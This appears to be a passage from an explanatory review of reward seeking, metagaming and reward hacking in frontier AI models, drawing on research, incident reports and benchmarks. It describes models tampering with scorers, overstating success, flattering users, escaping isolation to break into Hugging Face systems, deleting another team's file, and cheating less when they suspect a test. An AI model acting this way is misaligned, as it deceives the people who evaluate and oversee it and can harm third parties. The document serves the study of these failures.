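Training on invented documents may change more than the intended beliefs, so the trained model's behaviour may be a poor guide to the original model's. Højmark and colleagues did not compare the models before and after training on a wide range of unrelated prompts. They also revised the documents and the training many times before they got reliable results. If the method found no gap in a new model, they therefore could not tell whether the model was indifferent to its grader or the documents had failed to change its beliefs.

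Some of the invented facts are also hard to believe. A grader that enforces a rule about quotation marks is more plausible than a company leadership that treats the same rule as a matter of values, and a model might follow the grader partly for that reason. Højmark and colleagues concede that differences in plausibility could bias the size of a gap, but argue that they can't explain a change between checkpoints. That argument is reasonable as long as the documents are about equally believable to all the checkpoints.

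The experiments measure behaviour and do not examine the network's internal activity. The published examples of the models' reasoning are captioned as hand-picked, so they illustrate the aggregate results but add little support. The evidence for a rise comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks.

### Metagaming

The written reasoning of the same o3 checkpoints had already attracted attention. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), published by OpenAI, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya used the word "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the story a task presents. For example, a model might reason about whether hidden tests will run after it submits a program. The term comes from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge that a player has but their character would not.

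Metagaming differs from reward-seeking. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, point out that a model can think about its grader and then ignore what the grader rewards. A model can also act on beliefs about the grader without writing them down. In their tests of two o3 checkpoints, the models reasoned openly about a grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but took actions aimed at a grader in 39 to 42 per cent.

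Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that metagaming increased during o3's training, both in alignment tests and in difficult engineering tasks. In the alignment tests, the share of transcripts in which the model wrote that its alignment was being evaluated rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although this stage of training included no alignment tasks. Longer reasoning did not explain the increase, since metagaming also became more common in a test where reasoning length stayed about the same. Later checkpoints also searched their surroundings for a grading program more often.

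One comparison suggests that reasoning about the evaluation depends on what the model has to gain. In one version of a question-and-answer test, the model learned that scoring above a certain threshold would block its deployment, and this reasoning increased substantially over training. There was no such increase in a version where scoring below the threshold would block deployment, which gave the model no reason to do badly on purpose.

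More metagaming did not always mean worse behaviour. In a test where the model could misreport its answers to a safety board, it considered a growing range of ideas about what might earn reward, but its rate of misreporting ended close to where it began. A model can also be wrong about its grader. It may recognise an alignment test and still conclude that the test rewards obeying a dangerous instruction.

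### A hint about reward against an instruction

These tests are elaborate, and researchers often can't easily tell whether a model is reasoning about the grader or about whether the scenario is real. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a much simpler test. The researchers tell the model to give one kind of number, odd or even, but include a hint that the other kind will earn reward. The late o3 checkpoint followed the hint more often than either the early checkpoint or the released model for every wording of the instruction they tried.

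To check whether the model followed the hint only because it stood out, the researchers changed the hint's label. The model followed hints labelled with words such as "score" or "grade", increasingly so in later checkpoints, but not hints labelled "cost" or "loss". When the researchers wrote the hint in a programming language designed to be almost unreadable, the late checkpoint decoded it by reasoning alone and then followed it.

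Warnings reduced this behaviour but did not end it. The late checkpoint sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt included a warning that doing so was misaligned, or that a human would read the model's reasoning if it disobeyed the user. In some of these cases, the model reasoned its way to the conclusion that the threat of review was a bluff.

One innocent explanation of the result is that the model took the hint as a sign of what the developers really want, since both the instruction and the hint are in the prompt. The explicit warnings make this less likely, but the researchers say the results are tricky to interpret because the model works through almost every plausible reading.

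In the discussion below the post, one commenter argued that a model with hidden long-term aims would not reveal them in such a crude test, so the checkpoint was probably aiming only for the reward on the current task. A respondent replied that the model often convinced itself that nobody would catch it or that the developers intended the exploit. The respondent added that a model with long-term aims might correctly judge that developers would not retrain it over a toy problem, and concluded about the checkpoint that "we can't tell what it is".

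Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as a model that wants a high reward in the current episode, and argues that closely related motivations pose different risks. A model that seeks approval only to protect some other aim has no reason to keep satisfying a grader once the grader can no longer affect it.

### From checkpoints to released models

The experiments give good evidence that the late o3 checkpoint was more responsive to its beliefs about the grader than the early one. Nobody has released the late checkpoint. The public version of o3 went through safety training before release, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that this training had very uneven effects on metagaming.

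| Test | Late checkpoint | Released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| An impossible programming task, which the model may falsely claim to have finished | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Questions on which a high score blocks the model's deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% |
| Records that the model can falsify to avoid penalties | 54.9% | 2.7% |

In the test with records, the rate of misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. Safety training may have given the model better reasons for its behaviour, or taught it to stop writing down its reasoning about the grader, and OpenAI was still working on a way to tell these apart. In the questions test, the rate rose from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent. Højmark and colleagues warn that safety training can have a limited effect on a reward-seeking model if it teaches the model only what earns reward in certain settings.

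Metagaming seems to be rare in everyday use. Manual review confirmed it in about 0.01 per cent of sampled conversations with OpenAI's programming assistant inside the company, and in about 0.03 per cent of ChatGPT's replies in a sample of public traffic. The rates cover only metagaming that appeared in the models' writing, and they come from different models, so they do not show whether metagaming is more common in one product than the other.

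A model's internal activity could reveal reasoning that it does not write down. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of this activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, including cases where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of a grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. Anthropic described the changes in behaviour as mostly superficial, affecting style and presentation.

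The contrastive method has produced figures for some public models. Before Redwood's training, GPT-OSS 120b favoured the grader by an average of 33 points on comprehensions, and Kimi K2.5 by 2. The comparison is rough, because Kimi has no particular reason to care about the wishes of OpenAI's leadership, but it does not support the idea that every released model strongly prefers its grader. Højmark and colleagues tested o3 only at checkpoints from before its safety training, so the released model's score is unknown.

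Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* attributes much of the misbehaviour of current models to the way developers grade tasks that are hard to check. It adds that better grading might not be enough, because the structure of some training tasks may reward the appearance of success. In Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, Schoen similarly reads current models as mostly seeking reward or the grader's approval, not secretly pursuing a lasting goal. But Schoen adds that a model with a real long-term goal could behave in exactly the same way.

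## What has been observed in frontier models and deployed products

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days after finishing the rollout. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI then published an account of how it had changed the reward, so the episode shows unusually clearly the role of users' judgement in a real reward process.

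### Users' ratings and the ChatGPT update

ChatGPT's training combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). One update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this change, combined with others, weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings sometimes favoured agreeable answers. The updated model endorsed people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

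A hypothetical example shows how a new signal can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings average 0.4 for the frank answer and 0.9 for the flattering one. If the ratings have weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the frank answer scores higher only when w is below 0.375. Raising w from 0.3 to 0.4 would make training favour the flattering answer, even though neither signal has changed.

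OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes may each have contributed, including the new ratings signal and changes to ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. Its account does not compare models trained with and without the ratings signal, so the size of that signal's effect is unknown.

The model exploited a preference that users already had, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it tried to change that preference. This makes the case closer to gaming than to feedback tampering. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should reduce the reward for flattery that pleases users only briefly. But as Carroll and colleagues showed with Bob and the conspiracy theories, a system that optimises over a longer period can also increase its reward by changing what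 satisfies people.

The update passed its final checks partly because of the same preference. OpenAI tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before launch and decided to trust the users. The trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it was poorly suited to finding a fault in those ratings. OpenAI has since said it will block a launch over such concerns even when user trials look good.

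*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a second case, in which several versions of ChatGPT developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI had built a reward model to encourage a "nerdy" personality, and it mistakenly gave higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. The models learned to exploit this error by mentioning them, and OpenAI then used some of their answers to train new models, which spread the habit.

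### Models that interfere with the scoring program

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, found more direct interference in tests of programming and AI research. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives three examples from OpenAI's o3:

- Asked for a fast program, o3 wrote one that found the correct answer in the scorer's memory and returned it. It also disabled a step the scorer needed to measure running time, so the program seemed almost instantaneous.
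- In another task, o3 changed what "equal" meant, so that any comparison with the correct answer came out as a match.
- In a programming contest, it replaced the function that judged solutions with one that always reported success.

Copying the answer exploits a careless test. The other steps change how the computer calculates the score, and would count as reward tampering if the score were the model's reward. But METR points out that its tests give the model no reward. It takes the behaviour as evidence that o3 learned to cheat in training and carried this over to similar tasks.

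An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs on one set of tasks and in about 30 per cent on another. On one task in the second set, it eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that o3 may have cheated more on the second set because it could read the whole scoring function, though those tasks may also have been harder.

After o3 had planned one of these cheats, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered "yes". METR also added various instructions to one task and ran each version 20 times.

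| Addition to the prompt | Runs in which o3 planned to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help research on Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

None of the instructions in the table came close to stopping cheating. The difference between 80 and 95 per cent is only three runs, too few to show that any instruction made cheating worse.

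o3's aim is less clear. In many runs of one task, it wrote code to read the answers to contest problems, although the task supplied no answers. METR counted this as cheating because it looked like behaviour learned in training. o3 may have looked for answers out of habit, or it may have wrongly believed the files contained them and deliberately tried to score well.

People who attempted METR's tasks provide a rough comparison. Although they earned money for good scores, METR knew of only one who had cheated the way the models did. But people also had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them.

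METR's counts may be too low. When it applied two detection methods to the same runs of an older model, it found five cases in total, but only two showed up with both methods.

### Cheating in later models and in ordinary work

In many of the 2026 cases in Rogero's survey, models found answers without changing the scorer. The software company Cursor used an AI auditor to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a programming benchmark. The auditor judged that the model had retrieved a known solution in 63 per cent of the successful attempts. In June, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had extracted hidden tests and source code, and that it cheated more often than any other public model on one suite of tasks. METR therefore did not consider the results a robust measure of what the model could do.

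Models also cheat outside benchmarks. The research organisation Transluce searched records of real programming sessions for models that overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Rogero reports high rates of both, with severe cases in nearly 2 per cent of the sessions from one collection. An overstated success misleads the person who would judge the work, as in the simulated booking task where a model hid errors from users. It affects the reward only if that person's opinion is later used in training, and the survey does not establish whether it was.

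Evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often is mixed. Cursor found that they generally do, except for GPT models. On the ImpossibleBench benchmark, more capable models also generally cheated more, except for Claude models. On another benchmark, SpecBench, more capable models cheated less.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation got past the controls isolating them and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most agents already had the answer they needed but believed the grader would also check how they had found it, and in many cases this belief led them to continue. The grader did not check this, so their scores did not improve.

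The agents acted on a belief about how the grader worked, but did not influence the grader or the score. OpenAI calls this a failed attempt at metagaming. The case is better evidence about motive than most, because the agents wrote down their reasoning and simply wanting the answer would not explain why they continued. But other things also influenced them, including messages from other agents.

OpenAI also found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. In one training task, an agent earned a high reward by copying the program it was supposed to recreate. The agent exploited a real training reward, so this case is closer to the theory than METR's tests, where the score has no effect on the model.

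### Disclosures by developers and users

Developers now acknowledge that evaluation awareness, a model's belief that it is being tested, limits the evidence from their tests. OpenAI discusses how this affects its alignment results in the system card for GPT-6 Astra, which describes the model's safety tests. It also reports there that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. In its safety overview, OpenAI says that it improved Astra's alignment through changes ranging from the data used in early training to the grading in reinforcement learning. Better grading might have removed opportunities to earn reward by cheating, or it might have taught the model which behaviour graders look for. The number of flags is not enough to tell which happened.

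Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as one limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. The signs of grader awareness in Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity give this some support. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems reflected two alignment problems the company had already described in system cards: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. A model can have either problem without caring about its grader.

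Companies decide which incidents to look for and which to publish, and they can miss some even when they intend to disclose them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. The scan missed some relevant transcripts, and staff found a fourth incident among them while preparing records for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

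Users' reports are selective in a different way, because people are more likely to post about a striking failure than an ordinary success. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* presents 3,607 incidents collected from public posts and labelled by a language model. The model labelled 328 as sycophancy, 217 as reward hacking and 45 as tampering with tests. Nobody has verified the reports, and the collection has no count of sessions in which nothing went wrong, so it cannot show how often models cheat.

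### Current rates of cheating

A benchmark can supply the missing count by giving every model the same tasks. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often 20 models cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cawley (2026) covered the findings for TechRadar on 6 December in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. The table combines results from the tracker with others from a Ukrainian news report on the same test, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

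| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places. The figures compare models with one another, not the same model over time. They also cover more than interference with the reward process. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that Gray Swan counts three things as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another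 team was using. A single overall rate does not show how many cases involved the scorer.

Other tests from the same year had less reassuring results. In July, the UK AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and that most did not admit it when asked.

How often a model cheats also depends on what other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents in total. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so, and 94 per cent cheated when the teammate's cheat had been accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34 per cent still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating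 neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Because Vaid controlled what the agents saw, these experiments identify a cause of cheating, which a collection of incidents cannot do. They also suggest that a model that rarely cheats alone may cheat more often in a group.

### Suspicion of being tested

A falling rate of cheating may mean that developers have removed the tendency to cheat, or that models have learned to behave well when they suspect a test or to cheat in ways that graders miss. Cotra (2026) says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game companies' alignment benchmarks.

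A small experiment by a LessWrong contributor supports this concern. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a statement that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same statement lowered the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice describes the findings as very tentative.

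Suppose that a model cheats in 34 per cent of runs when it does not suspect a test and in 7 per cent when it does. If it suspects a share s of the tests, a benchmark will report a rate of

34 − 27s per cent

If s rises from 0 to 0.9, the reported cheating rate falls from 34 to about 10 per cent, even though the model would cheat just as often when it thought the work was real. The true difference could be larger than the measured one, because Fable 5.2 may have suspected a test in some runs even without the extra statement.

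A model that suspects it is being tested is not always more careful. In the four incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to real systems. METR suggests that a model may cheat because it sees a task as a game in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge. A benchmark could therefore overstate or understate how often a model cheats in ordinary use. Running each task with and without a statement that it is a test would at least show how much the result depends on whether the model believes it is being tested.

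Subtle cheating is harder to account for. On most tasks in a benchmark that peralice helped to build, Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated, but in some flagged cases that first looked like false alarms, it had misreported numbers in its code in a way that hid what its solution did. Its average cheating rate was about 10 per cent, against about 30 per cent for Opus 5.5. Gray Swan found the same rate for both models, so even the comparison depends on the test. In 2025, METR warned that penalising detected cheating could make it harder to detect, and that if blatant cheating disappeared, researchers would need to look more carefully for what remained.

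In a later METR paper, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. They thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report came nowhere near ruling out misalignment with confidence, and that its methods might miss an increase in risk. Some examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version also gave them a lower opinion of its monitoring than they would have formed from the published evidence alone.

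Jurkovic and colleagues had limited access to evidence. They called their review relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to block or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during the company's checks. The reviewers' reason for accepting the claim of low risk would weaken as models improved, even if the rate of cheating on benchmarks stayed close to zero.
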